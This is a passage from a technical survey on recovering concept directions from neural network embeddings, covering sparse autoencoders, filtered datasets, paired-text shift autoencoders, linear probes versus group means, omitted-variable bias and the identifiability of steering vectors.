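Even when a dictionary is consistent, we do not know whether its level of detail is correct. A ReLU SAE trained on CLIP had one atom that responded to beer-related objects in general. ConSDL had five atoms pointing in similar directions, which responded to more specific features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Both are easy to interpret, and we do not know which, if either, matches the directions that CLIP combines.

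### Tests with known language concepts

Labelled text can partly substitute for a known dictionary. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as science or news. They trained several kinds of SAE on the embeddings of these sentences in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each label, they found the atom whose loadings correlated with it most strongly, then averaged these correlations. This average is also called MCC, but it measures only how well the best-matching atom tracks each label and does not compare whole dictionaries.

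Linear probes, which learn from the labels, did substantially better than the SAEs unless two concepts had a correlation above 0.9 in the training data. An SAE trained on differences between pairs of embeddings was the best or nearly the best of the methods without labels. SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences.

The SAEs retained the concepts, since simple classifiers could predict every label from the full set of loadings. Most atoms were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many atoms. A classifier generally needed about 10 of them to reach its best accuracy.

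When Mueller and colleagues changed the loading of the atom most informative about a concept, the change often affected several other concepts too. An atom can therefore detect a concept well even if its direction differs from the one the concept adds to an embedding, just as the vectors that recover loadings differ from the concept directions.

The labels may not be the true concepts either. A language model may represent "science" by combining narrower directions for physics, medicine and laboratory work instead of using a single direction. An SAE that found those narrower directions would score poorly on this test even though its dictionary was correct.

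## Recovering concepts from several datasets or from paired examples

Separating the concepts in a single unlabelled collection of embeddings requires an assumption about the loadings, such as independence or sparsity. Comparisons between embeddings can replace part of that assumption. For example, the embedding of "queen" minus that of "king" lies close to the gender direction, regardless of how common gendered words are or which other concepts they occur with. Pairs that differ in one known concept are scarce, so recent methods also use comparisons in which several unknown concepts change at once.

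### Datasets filtered by concept

*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) compares a general dataset with versions filtered for particular concepts. It assumes that each input, such as an image, equals f(z), where z is a list of hidden numbers and f is an unknown smooth function that gives different inputs for different z. An atomic concept such as redness is a vector a, and the inner product a·z is the amount of redness. The hidden vectors z of all inputs with the same redness therefore lie on one flat surface. Because a measures redness, it corresponds to a reading vector and not to the direction that redness adds to an embedding.

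Suppose someone estimates the redness of every input, with a Gaussian error of variance σ², and keeps the inputs whose estimate equals b. If p is the density of the original dataset, the filtered density is proportional to p(z)·exp(−(b − a·z)²/2σ²). Rajendran and colleagues call this a concept-conditional distribution. Dividing by p(z) and taking logarithms gives

log p_filtered(z) − log p(z) = −(a·z)²/(2σ²) + b(a·z)/σ² + constant.

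The original density cancels in the ratio, so it can have any shape, and the concepts can be correlated. The ratio depends on the input only through its redness. The unknown function f does not affect the ratio either, so a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can estimate the ratio from the images.

For example, let z follow a standard Gaussian distribution in the plane, for which ICA cannot find any axes. Let (1, 0) measure redness and (0.6, 0.8) measure size. Filtering for redness 2 with σ² = 1 moves the mean to (1, 0) and halves the variance along the first axis, but leaves the distribution along the second axis unchanged. Filtering for size narrows the distribution along (0.6, 0.8) in the same way. The two filtered distributions therefore reveal both reading vectors, even though these are not perpendicular.

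The analyst usually cannot observe z, so one filtered dataset shows only how far an input's redness is from the filter's center b. If b is 2, inputs with redness 1 and 3 look the same. A second filter centered at −1 distinguishes them. Subtracting the second filter's log-ratio from the first filter's cancels the squared terms and leaves 3(a·z) plus a constant. Recovering one concept therefore requires three datasets, the original and two filtered versions.

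For n atomic concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 2 datasets, including the original, and that number is usually enough. With redness and size, an analyst could filter the original once for redness, once for size and once for both at different levels. The analyst doesn't need to know which concepts each filter used. But for every pair of concepts, at least one filter must use the first without the second, and another must use the second without the first. If every red object in the data is large and every large object is red, no method can distinguish the two concepts.

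The number of datasets needed does not depend on the dimension of the hidden space. In an example from Rajendran and colleagues, five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions require about seven datasets, whereas methods that intervene on one hidden factor at a time require about 1,000. The theorem recovers the amount of each concept up to order, scale and a constant shift, and the hidden space only up to a linear map. It gives no information about concepts that no filter used. When there are fewer concepts than dimensions, the concept directions are not uniquely determined, because many vectors raise redness by one unit and leave size unchanged while changing other things. The theorem also does not imply that a particular network's embedding is linear in these concepts, which is a separate assumption.

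Rajendran and colleagues ran small synthetic tests with two to four concepts and at most eight hidden dimensions. They trained a network, whose last layer had the quadratic form above, to distinguish each filtered dataset from the original. The correlation between recovered and true concept values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, and R², which allows for linear mixing of the concepts, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99.

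They also embedded computer-generated images of simple objects with two CLIP models and used logistic regression to fit a vector for each known factor. On held-out images, the values for cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids clustered around separate levels, and the values from the two models were roughly linearly related. This result supports the geometric definition of a concept, but it doesn't show that concepts can be recovered from filtered datasets, because the regression used the labels.

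Rajendran and colleagues suggest that captions act as natural filters, since the images captioned "a dog" form one filtered dataset and those captioned "a red flower" form another. Correlations within the original collection don't affect the argument. If dogs often appear on grass, for example, the filtered images can show more grass too. But the filter must depend only on the named concepts. If the dog pictures come from a pet website and the general collection comes from street cameras, the density ratio also depends on the lighting and the camera.

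### Sparse differences between paired texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, assume that a language model's embeddings follow the linear model. If two texts have loadings z and z′, their embeddings differ by C(z′ − z), so every concept with the same loading in both texts cancels. In one of their examples, a round frame changes from pretty, pink and matte to ugly, grey and metallic. The difference contains only those three concepts, because the shape and the object stay the same.

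Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair. The directions of these concepts must be linearly independent, so V can contain at most d concepts. The full dictionary may be far larger, because superposition is harmless among concepts that never change within a pair.

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) works as follows:

1. Subtract the embedding of the first text from that of the second.
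2. Apply a linear encoder with an offset, which gives one estimated change in loading for each concept in V.
3. Apply a linear decoder with an offset, which rebuilds the difference. Each column of the decoder is a candidate concept direction.

Training minimises the squared error while keeping the average number of non-zero changes below a limit. Gradient descent cannot handle a count directly, so in practice the limit applies to the average absolute size of the changes.

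Without the limit, a perfect reconstruction determines the directions only up to an invertible matrix, the familiar ambiguity Q. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the limit equals the true average number of changes, the optimal SSAE recovers the directions up to order and scale. The pairs must meet two conditions:

- For any two concepts in V, some pairs change the first and leave the second fixed, and other pairs do the reverse.
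- Among pairs that change the same concepts, the sizes of the changes vary freely, without all falling in a smaller subspace.

The proof compares true loadings with mixed ones. Suppose a mixed loading equals the change in gender plus half the change in language. Apart from rare cancellations, it is non-zero whenever either concept changes. If language sometimes changes without gender, mixing therefore adds non-zero loadings and exceeds the limit on them. The proof works even if nine of ten concepts change in every pair, provided that each concept stays fixed in some pairs.

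Pairs can also separate a general concept from a special case, including "dog" and "dachshund", which a sparse dictionary of single embeddings could not separate. If a pair shows a dachshund and a poodle, the breed changes while "dog" can stay fixed. If it shows a poodle and a cat, "dog" changes while "dachshund" stays at zero.

The second condition excludes yes-or-no concepts that always change by the same amount. Suppose a third of the pairs change only gender, a third only language and a third both, always by one unit and in the same direction. The differences are then c₁, c₂ and c₁ + c₂. Describing one pair of each kind takes four non-zero loadings whether the atoms are c₁ and c₂ or c₁ and c₁ + c₂, so counting loadings cannot show whether the second concept is "French" or "feminine and French". The limit on absolute size that the SSAE uses in practice does favour c₁ and c₂ here if they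 are perpendicular, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Tests of sparse shift autoencoders

The SSAE was tested on synthetic data built to satisfy the assumptions. With 3, 4 and 10 changing concepts, its loadings had correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.993 with the true changes, compared with 0.873, 0.835 and 0.769 for an affine baseline.

For language models, Joshi and colleagues measured how well the best-matching loading tracked each concept label. They compared the SSAE with a linear probe and with an SAE that other researchers had trained on a large text collection.

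| Pairs | Gemma-2-2B: SSAE | SAE | Probe | Pythia-70M: SSAE | SAE | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change gender, language or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 | 0.720 | 0.709 | 0.688 |
| Words that change to or from French or German | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.577 |
| Sycophantic and other answers | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.493 | 0.983 |
| Refusals and other answers | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 | 0.478 | 0.415 | 0.567 |
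| Biographies | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.973 | 0.792 | 0.752 | 0.946 |

The SSAE's largest advantage over the SAE, 0.905 against 0.576, almost disappeared on Pythia-70M, where the SSAE's scores also varied by about 0.07 between runs. On sycophancy, refusal and biographies, the probe did better in both models. The SSAE also beat the SAE on three other datasets, but only one concept changed in each, so there were no mixed concepts to separate. The earlier comparison by Mueller and colleagues is consistent with these results.

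The theorem also assumes that the SSAE has exactly one loading per changing concept. Nobody knows that number for ordinary text, so Joshi and colleagues used as many loadings as the embedding has dimensions. In a separate test on the word lists, using more loadings than concepts lowered the correlation from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76. They could not tell whether the extra loadings mixed concepts, because splitting one concept over several loadings could also lower the correlation.

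Joshi and colleagues used the larger model Llama-3.1-8B only in a steering test. They added learned directions to embeddings and compared the results with the embeddings of texts in which the target concept had changed. The cosine similarity was highest at the last layer and almost as high around layers 13 to 15. This similarity can be high even for a poor direction, because the original and changed texts share most of their content.

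In another test, a gender direction required less strength than the SAE's direction to make Gemma-2-2B produce female pronouns. But different vectors can steer a model equally well, so this is weak evidence that the direction is correct. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists sparsity and validation in several environments among the assumptions that can make steering vectors identifiable. Joshi and colleagues ran a better check with an English-to-French direction that an SSAE had learned from words for occupations. The direction also worked on words for household objects, where the SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

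### Concepts that distinguish classes

Class labels are easier to find than matched pairs. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that comparing classes can recover concepts without a linear model. The proof assumes that an unknown smooth, invertible function turns the hidden concepts into an image, and that each class has its own set of relevant concepts. In the paper's example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells.

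Comparing the two classes separates the concepts unique to each from the concepts of the other. The estimate for "shell" does not depend on any shark concept. The estimates for "predator" and "sleek body" do not depend on "ocean" or "shell", but they may still mix with each other. Separating them requires other classes, such as a predator without a sleek body and a sleek animal that is not a predator.

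The method can recover every class-dependent concept separately only if the classes satisfy a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, the classes that lack it must together contain all the other class-dependent concepts. A set of dog breeds that all share "barks" and "furry" fails this condition because no breed has one trait without the other. The method can separate concepts that do not depend on the class, such as lighting and temperature, from the rest as a group, but it cannot separate them from each other without further assumptions about which concepts affect which pixels.

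Because the theorem drops the linear model, it recovers each concept's value only up to an arbitrary invertible function, so equal steps on the recovered scale need not be equal steps in the concept. It also yields no direction in an embedding. Zheng and colleagues still assume that the class-dependent concepts are independent once the class is known. "Wings" and "feathers" may satisfy this among birds, but grass and sunlight probably remain correlated among pictures of dogs. The proof also takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, whereas real class labels are discrete.

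In synthetic tests, the recovered concepts correlated more strongly with the true ones when the data met the structural condition. On photographs of clothing, changing one recovered value altered the sleeve length of a pullover, and changing another altered its torso length. Zheng and colleagues highlighted the concepts that varied most and judged them by eye, so these examples show that some recovered concepts are interpretable but do not establish that they are the true ones. On photographs of faces, some concepts remained mixed across classes.

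### Tasks that determine only a subspace

Variation across datasets does not always identify individual directions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* studies tasks that a model infers from examples in its prompt. In the paper's simplified setting, the label for input x in task t is y = (Uβₜ)·x plus noise. The r columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors shared by all tasks, and βₜ contains the r coefficients specific to task t.

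If the inputs have mean zero and a known covariance matrix Λ, the average of xy within a task is ΛUβₜ. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ leaves Uβₜ, a vector in the shared subspace. If r of the vectors βₜ are linearly independent, the tasks together therefore determine the whole subspace. The analyst must know which examples belong to which task, because the average over all tasks is zero when the βₜ average to zero.

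The axes remain unknown because, for any rotation R, replacing U with UR and βₜ with Rᵀβₜ leaves every label unchanged. In three dimensions, two tasks with vectors (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) determine the horizontal plane, and further tasks in that plane add no information about the axes. If each task used only some of the r coordinates, and the combinations varied across tasks, the sparsity argument for pairs could identify the axes. The model instead assumes that βₜ has a spherical Gaussian distribution, which rotation does not change.

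An experiment on Llama-3-8B shows that a subspace can be useful even when its axes are not identified. Each prompt contained 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as country to capital, and the corrupted versions had shuffled answers. Copying a learned 73-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional embedding from the intact run into the corrupted one raised accuracy from 40.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 66.0 percent for intact prompts. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect. Attempts to switch the model to a different relation succeeded in 58.8 percent of cases with the learned subspace and 2.3 percent with a random subspace of the same size.

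The subspace carries information that the model uses. But the experiment copied it at layer 30, close to the output, where the embedding may already contain the answer, so the result does not show that the 73 dimensions represent the relation separately from its answers. The result would also be the same for any choice of axes within those dimensions.

### What the data must supply

The methods ask for different data and recover different things:

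| Method | Data required | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered datasets (Rajendran and colleagues) | An original dataset and usually n + 1 filtered versions | The amounts of n concepts, up to order, scale and shift |
| Paired texts (Joshi and colleagues) | Pairs that change at most d concepts in total | The directions of those concepts, up to order and scale |
| Classes (Zheng and colleagues) | Inputs with class labels | Class-dependent concepts up to invertible functions, and the rest as a group |
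| Tasks (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*) | Labelled examples from at least r known tasks | The shared subspace |

Filtered datasets, pairs and classes must all meet the same requirement to separate individual concepts. For any two concepts, each must be involved in at least one filter, change within a pair, or class that does not involve the other.

Suppose instead that language and gender change together in every pair. If they always change by the same amounts, all the differences lie on one line, and an SSAE can find only one concept, "feminine and French". If the amounts vary independently, the SSAE recovers only the plane that the two directions span, as with the jack-o'-lanterns and dark backgrounds. In either case, adding more pairs of the same kind does not separate the two concepts.

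A one-sided dependence allows partial recovery. If language sometimes changes alone but gender never does, the pairs in which only language changes determine its direction. The direction of gender remains ambiguous, as the direction of "dachshund" does in a sparse dictionary. The estimated changes in gender are still correct up to scale, but the estimated changes in language include part of the gender change.

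In theory, any positive share of pairs that change only gender removes this ambiguity, but a small share may not be enough in practice. If 1 percent of pairs change only gender, using the wrong direction adds an average of only 0.01 non-zero loadings per pair, a penalty that reconstruction error could easily outweigh.

Ordinary text may not supply suitable pairs. Joshi and colleagues propose drawing any two texts from a dataset. This would provide varied pairs, but V would then include almost every concept that varies in the dataset. If there are more of these concepts than embedding dimensions, their directions cannot be linearly independent, and the guarantee no longer applies.

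Carefully edited pairs keep V small, but unintended changes are easy to miss. For a dataset meant to vary only in language, Joshi and colleagues list examples that include "headmaster" and "headmistress", which differ in gender. Nobody observes which concepts change in a pair, so an analyst cannot check the variety condition directly. Held-out pairs that change one known concept offer a partial test, because only one loading should respond to them. This test requires concept labels, even though training an SSAE does not.

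## Linear probes and group means when concepts occur together

When inputs are labeled for a concept, an analyst can use two simpler methods that need neither sparse loadings nor matched pairs. One is to train a linear probe to predict the label from the embedding. The other is to subtract the mean embedding of inputs without the concept from the mean of those with it, which gives the group-mean direction. The probe's weight vector and the group-mean direction usually differ, and when concepts occur together, both can differ from the vector that the concept adds to an embedding. Researchers still often treat either one as the direction of the concept.

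### Reading and writing directions

Suppose an embedding is e = yc + n, where y is the loading of one labelled concept, c is its concept direction, and n is everything else in the embedding, including other concepts. We assume for now that n is uncorrelated with y, but the entries of n may be correlated with one another, with covariance matrix Σ. The vector c determines how the concept changes the embedding. To read the concept from the embedding, we need a vector w whose inner product with e tracks y.

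That inner product is (w·c)y + w·n, so the best w maximises the ratio of signal to noise, (w·c)²/(wᵀΣw). Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the ratio into (u·Σ^(−1/2)c)²/‖u‖², which is highest when u is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)c. The best reading direction is therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹c.

The direction w matches c only if c is an eigenvector of Σ, for instance when the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise w tilts away from c to cancel noise.

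Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed how misleading this tilt can be in brain recordings. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the signal, so the best reading vector is (1, −1), even though the second sensor records none of the signal. In another example, two conditions have mean recordings (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise has variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The writing direction is (1, 0), but the best reading direction is (1, 2), which gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first although it carries no signal. Reading along (1, 2) instead of (1, 0) raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

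We can get back from w to c by taking the covariance between the embedding and the probe's score w·e. If y has variance v, the embeddings have covariance Σ + vccᵀ, and

(Σ + vccᵀ)Σ⁻¹c = (1 + v cᵀΣ⁻¹c)c,

which is a multiple of c. For several probes at once, Haufe and colleagues prove that the matching writing directions are the columns of

C = ΣₑWS⁻¹,

where Σₑ is the covariance of the embeddings, the columns of W are the reading vectors, and S is the covariance of the probes' scores. No other choice of C leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the scores.

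Converting a probe fitted by ordinary least squares gives the covariance between the embedding and the label. With a yes-or-no label, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the group means. Linear discriminant analysis, another standard probe, uses the formula for w above with the group-mean direction in place of c, so converting it also gives the group-mean direction. The analyst could have computed this direction without training either probe.

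Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the distinction in three language models. They built a family of directions

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means and Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. A small λ gives a discriminant probe, and a very large λ gives the group-mean direction. For truthfulness and sentiment, they measured how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and steering worked better closer to the group-mean direction.

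We would expect this if group means approximate the writing direction. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the group-mean direction. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched, so the strongest steering direction depends partly on which texts are used.

Reading and writing directions also transfer differently between models. An invertible matrix M that maps one model's embeddings to another's also maps the writing directions, but a reading direction w must become M⁻ᵀw to give the same scores. Real models differ in dimension, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted a separate map each way and used the transpose of the reverse map for probes. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. Transferred group-mean directions kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs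 of models, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria.

### How far apart the two directions can be

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a concept's reading and writing directions can be almost perpendicular. The reading vector bᵢ of concept i only needs an inner product near 1 with the concept's writing vector aᵢ and near 0 with those of other concepts, so the writing vectors can point in similar directions.

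Their construction starts from perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, with two further perpendicular vectors p and q. Set

aᵢ = uᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = uᵢ + 3q.

Then bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ = 0 for every other concept j, so the readings are exact. But aᵢ and bᵢ both have length √10, so the cosine between them is only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The writing directions of any two concepts have a cosine of 0.9. If the uᵢ are only nearly perpendicular, the same construction fits many more concepts than dimensions, with small reading errors.

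Limiting the lengths of the vectors limits the angle between the two directions. If no vector is longer than γ and no reading of a single concept is off by more than ε, the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the example, γ² is 10 and ε is 0, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the actual cosine. With γ = 1 and no error, the reading and writing directions for each concept coincide, and the directions for different concepts are perpendicular.

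The bound follows directly from the definition of cosine and doesn't show that trained networks keep these vectors short. Keeping them short may help, because long reading vectors amplify noise. With equal noise in every direction, a reading vector of length √10 picks up √10 times as much noise as one of length 1.

Reading every concept with a linear probe also takes more dimensions than storing the concepts. When s of k concepts are active, a nonlinear search such as FISTA needs about s·log(k/s) dimensions, up to a constant factor. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading requires nearly s² log k dimensions if it has to work for every combination of s concepts. A linear probe can therefore fail to read a concept that the embedding contains and a sparse search could find.

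### The bias from an omitted concept

So far, the rest of the embedding has been uncorrelated with the labelled concept. Concepts that occur together break this assumption. Let c₁ and c₂ be perpendicular directions of length one for "dog" and "grass". Suppose half the images show a dog, and grass appears in 80 percent of the images with a dog and 20 percent of those without. The mean embedding is then c₁ + 0.8c₂ with a dog and 0.2c₂ without, so the group-mean direction is

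(c₁ + 0.8c₂) − 0.2c₂ = c₁ + 0.6c₂.

This is about 31 degrees away from c₁. In general, every other concept adds its own direction to the result, multiplied by the difference between its average loading in the two groups. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

If the images have labels for both concepts, we can compare like with like. Among images with grass, the mean with a dog minus the mean without is exactly c₁, and the same is true among images without grass. Joint regression on both labels combines these comparisons. Each label has variance 0.25 and their covariance is 0.15, so the regression solves

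0.25b₁ + 0.15b₂ = 0.25c₁ + 0.15c₂
0.15b₁ + 0.25b₂ = 0.15c₁ + 0.25c₂

for the estimated directions b₁ and b₂. The left-hand sides come from the labels and the right-hand sides from the covariance of each label with the embeddings. The only solution is b₁ = c₁ and b₂ = c₂. Zhou and Gerych, whose method appears below, call such estimates partial effects. The concept directions do not have to be perpendicular, but the labels must not be perfectly correlated.

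Without the label for grass, only 0.25b₁ = 0.25c₁ + 0.15c₂ remains, and its solution is the group-mean direction again. More images make this estimate more precise but don't bring it any closer to c₁. The regression also cannot detect the problem. If y₁ and y₂ are the loadings of "dog" and "grass", every embedding equals

(c₁ + 0.6c₂)y₁ + c₂(y₂ − 0.6y₁),

and the second term is uncorrelated with the dog label, just as ordinary noise would be. Finding the direction for grass without a label would require a further assumption, such as sparsity.

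A discriminant probe trained only on the dog label behaves differently. Suppose the embeddings also contain noise of variance σ² in every direction. Within each group, the presence of grass still varies, with variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the covariance within groups is σ²I + 0.16c₂c₂ᵀ. The probe's direction is then

w ∝ c₁ + [0.6σ²/(σ² + 0.16)]c₂.

When σ² = 0.01, the probe's direction is only 2 degrees from c₁, because the embedding shows clearly whether a dog is present and grass adds little evidence. The angle grows to 27 degrees when σ² = 1, because grass is then useful evidence that a dog is present.

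The probe's good result at low noise depends on the directions being perpendicular. If c₁ is (1, 0) and c₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the probe's direction tilts away from c₂, as a reading vector should to avoid interference. The table gives the angle between each estimate and c₁.

| Method | Perpendicular directions | Directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Group means, dog label only | 31° | 19° |
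| Discriminant probe, dog label only, σ² = 0.01 | 2° | 32° |
| Joint regression, both labels | 0° | 0° |

An analyst with only the dog label can't tell which column applies, and so can't know whether to trust the probe or the group means. Converting the probe into a writing direction gives the group-mean direction, so it doesn't help. In the first column, this would increase the error from 2 to 31 degrees.

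*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) suggests a partial remedy for concepts that exclude one another, as different objects in one small image patch may. It computes the covariance with a concept's loading only over samples that contain that concept, where the competing concepts are absent. The loadings must vary among those samples, so a yes-or-no label is not enough.

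In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured a related bias in simulated images, where they knew how much each concept influenced the network's embeddings. As the correlation between irrelevant and influential concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 12-fold. With their own method, ICON, it grew at most 1.2-fold. ICON divides the variance of the embeddings among all the labelled concepts at once. It assigns variance that several concepts share to the strongest of them, a convention that does not establish which concept is responsible.

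ICON also reports the share of variance that no labelled concept explains. A large share can be a sign of a missing concept, but this share shrinks as the missing concept becomes more correlated with a labelled one, while the bias grows. In the example with perpendicular directions and no noise, the dog label leaves 32 percent of the variance unexplained. If grass instead appeared in 95 percent of dog images and 5 percent of the others, only 9.5 percent would be unexplained, but the group-mean direction would be 42 degrees from the dog direction.

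### Joint regression on 256 concepts

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) applied joint regression to a vocabulary of 256 visual concepts. They used SigLIP 2 embeddings of object photographs from the THINGS dataset. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, embeds images and captions in the same space. To build the vocabulary, they gave each of the 18,211 training images to a language model, which listed its visible properties. This produced 1,349 phrases. They dropped the rare phrases, merged those that matched the same kinds of object, and kept the 256 most common groups, skipping a few near-duplicates.

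The language model then labeled each image as having or lacking each of the 256 concepts, because regression would otherwise have treated every property missing from an image's original list as absent. This raised the average number of properties per image from 8.2 to 22.5.

If A holds the embeddings and Y the labels, both centred, the estimated partial effects are the rows of

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹YᵀA/n,

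where n is the number of images and α is a ridge penalty, which stabilises the estimates for rare or strongly correlated concepts. The penalty brings back some of the bias, since the rows of B approach the group-mean directions as α grows. In the dog-and-grass example, the value that Zhou and Gerych used, 0.01, would leave the estimate 2 degrees off. If each concept appeared in 9 percent of images, which is the average in their data, the same correlation would leave it about 6 degrees off.

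Even perfectly estimated partial effects can overlap, because the true directions may not be perpendicular. Zhou and Gerych therefore also trained adapters, small nonlinear networks that convert the 1,536-number embeddings into 256-number ones. The training objective keeps images close to their matching captions and pushes the estimated partial effects towards being perpendicular.

They measured overlap as the root-mean-square inner product between the directions of different concepts, which is 0 when all the directions are perpendicular. In a retrieval test, they ranked 278 images by the sum of their scores for ten concepts and checked whether the image with those ten concepts was in the top five. Guessing would succeed about 2 percent of the time. The test images showed kinds of object absent from the training data.

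| Adapter training | Estimator of directions | Overlap | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image–caption matching only | Group means | 0.171 | 0.572 |
| Image–caption matching only | Partial effects | 0.111 | 0.575 |
| Image–caption matching only | Partial effects, then made perpendicular | 0 | 0.657 |
| Also separates group means | Group means | 0.124 | 0.620 |
| Also separates group means | Partial effects | 0.109 | 0.518 |
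| Also separates partial effects (ConceptBasis) | Partial effects | 0.057 | 0.728 |

The first two rows use the same embeddings, so the change of estimator alone reduces overlap from 0.171 to 0.111, and it leaves retrieval almost unchanged. The further drop to 0.057 and most of the gain in retrieval come from training, which changes the embeddings. Training makes the new embeddings easier to use, but these improvements are not evidence about the directions in SigLIP 2. Even the first two rows describe adapted embeddings rather than the original ones.

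Low overlap is also weak evidence that directions are correct. Random directions in 256 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.063, slightly above that of ConceptBasis. The method in the third row gets zero overlap by replacing the estimated directions with the nearest perpendicular set, whether or not the true directions are perpendicular. An adapter trained directly on a version of the retrieval test scored 0.822 with an overlap of 0.104, so good retrieval doesn't require especially low overlap.

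Group means predicted labels better than ConceptBasis, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 against 0.868. Zhou and Gerych measured this on the 174 concepts that their vocabulary shares with SpLiCE, a method that decomposes embeddings over a fixed list of words. They attribute the difference to correlated concepts, which help group means predict labels, as in the dog-and-grass example with high noise. But the two methods also used different adapters. Partial effects scored 0.900 with the adapter trained for retrieval, which suggests that much of the difference comes from pushing the directions apart.

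Zhou and Gerych acknowledge that their regression controls only for concepts in the vocabulary. The labels describe the named object and exclude its background, so grass behind a dog would be an omitted concept by design. The same language model labelled both the training and test images, so the test cannot reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

### Probe accuracy and alignment with a concept

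Researchers often judge a concept direction by how accurately its probe predicts the label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether a probe could predict the label accurately when none of its training images contained the concept. They used 148 kinds of object and embeddings from ResNet50, an image classifier. For each kind, such as horses, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without a horse.

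On new images, the ordinary probes detected their objects with an average accuracy of 81 percent, and the probes trained on false positives reached 74 percent. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A probe can therefore achieve most of the ordinary probes' gain over guessing by using only features that accompany or resemble the object.

The average cosine between the two probes was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The cosine is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy, because the second probe's positive examples are images that score highly on the first, so the two vectors would be somewhat similar even if the first were correct. Some false positives may also share real features with the object, as a cow does with a horse.

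Images that strongly activated the probes support the inference more directly. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of open sky. Group-mean directions gave nearly identical images, so avoiding classifiers did not solve the problem. Probes trained with outlines of the object responded more to the car itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore recommend that, in addition to accuracy, researchers measure how well a probe's response matches the object's outline and how well it withstands changes to the image.

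The training data also left the probes' directions underdetermined. The embeddings had far more dimensions than there were training images, and a linear probe could separate the training images perfectly for each of the 148 objects. Many directions separate them equally well, and different optimisation algorithms choose different ones.

### What steering tests can establish

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that steering, like accuracy, cannot identify a direction. Steering means adding a vector to an embedding, here to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's outputs is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the embedding. If Jv₀ = 0 for some non-zero v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged to first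 order.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if such a v₀ exists. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each embedding dimension, so it has many more rows than columns and its null space may contain only zero. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ would have to lie in its null space for every prompt.

The paper supports its assumption by counting the directions in which embeddings vary appreciably, which gives 57 to 63 of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. This count measures the covariance of the embeddings, not J, and a direction in which embeddings rarely vary can still affect the output strongly. The count uses only 200 prompts, so it could not have exceeded 200 for any network. The paper acknowledges that it does not verify that the two null spaces coincide.

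In the main experiment, the researchers added a random perpendicular vector of length one to each steering vector and used classifiers to score traits such as politeness in the resulting text. They compared these scores with those from the original vectors using Cohen's d, the difference in mean scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated the effects as equivalent if d was below 0.2. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

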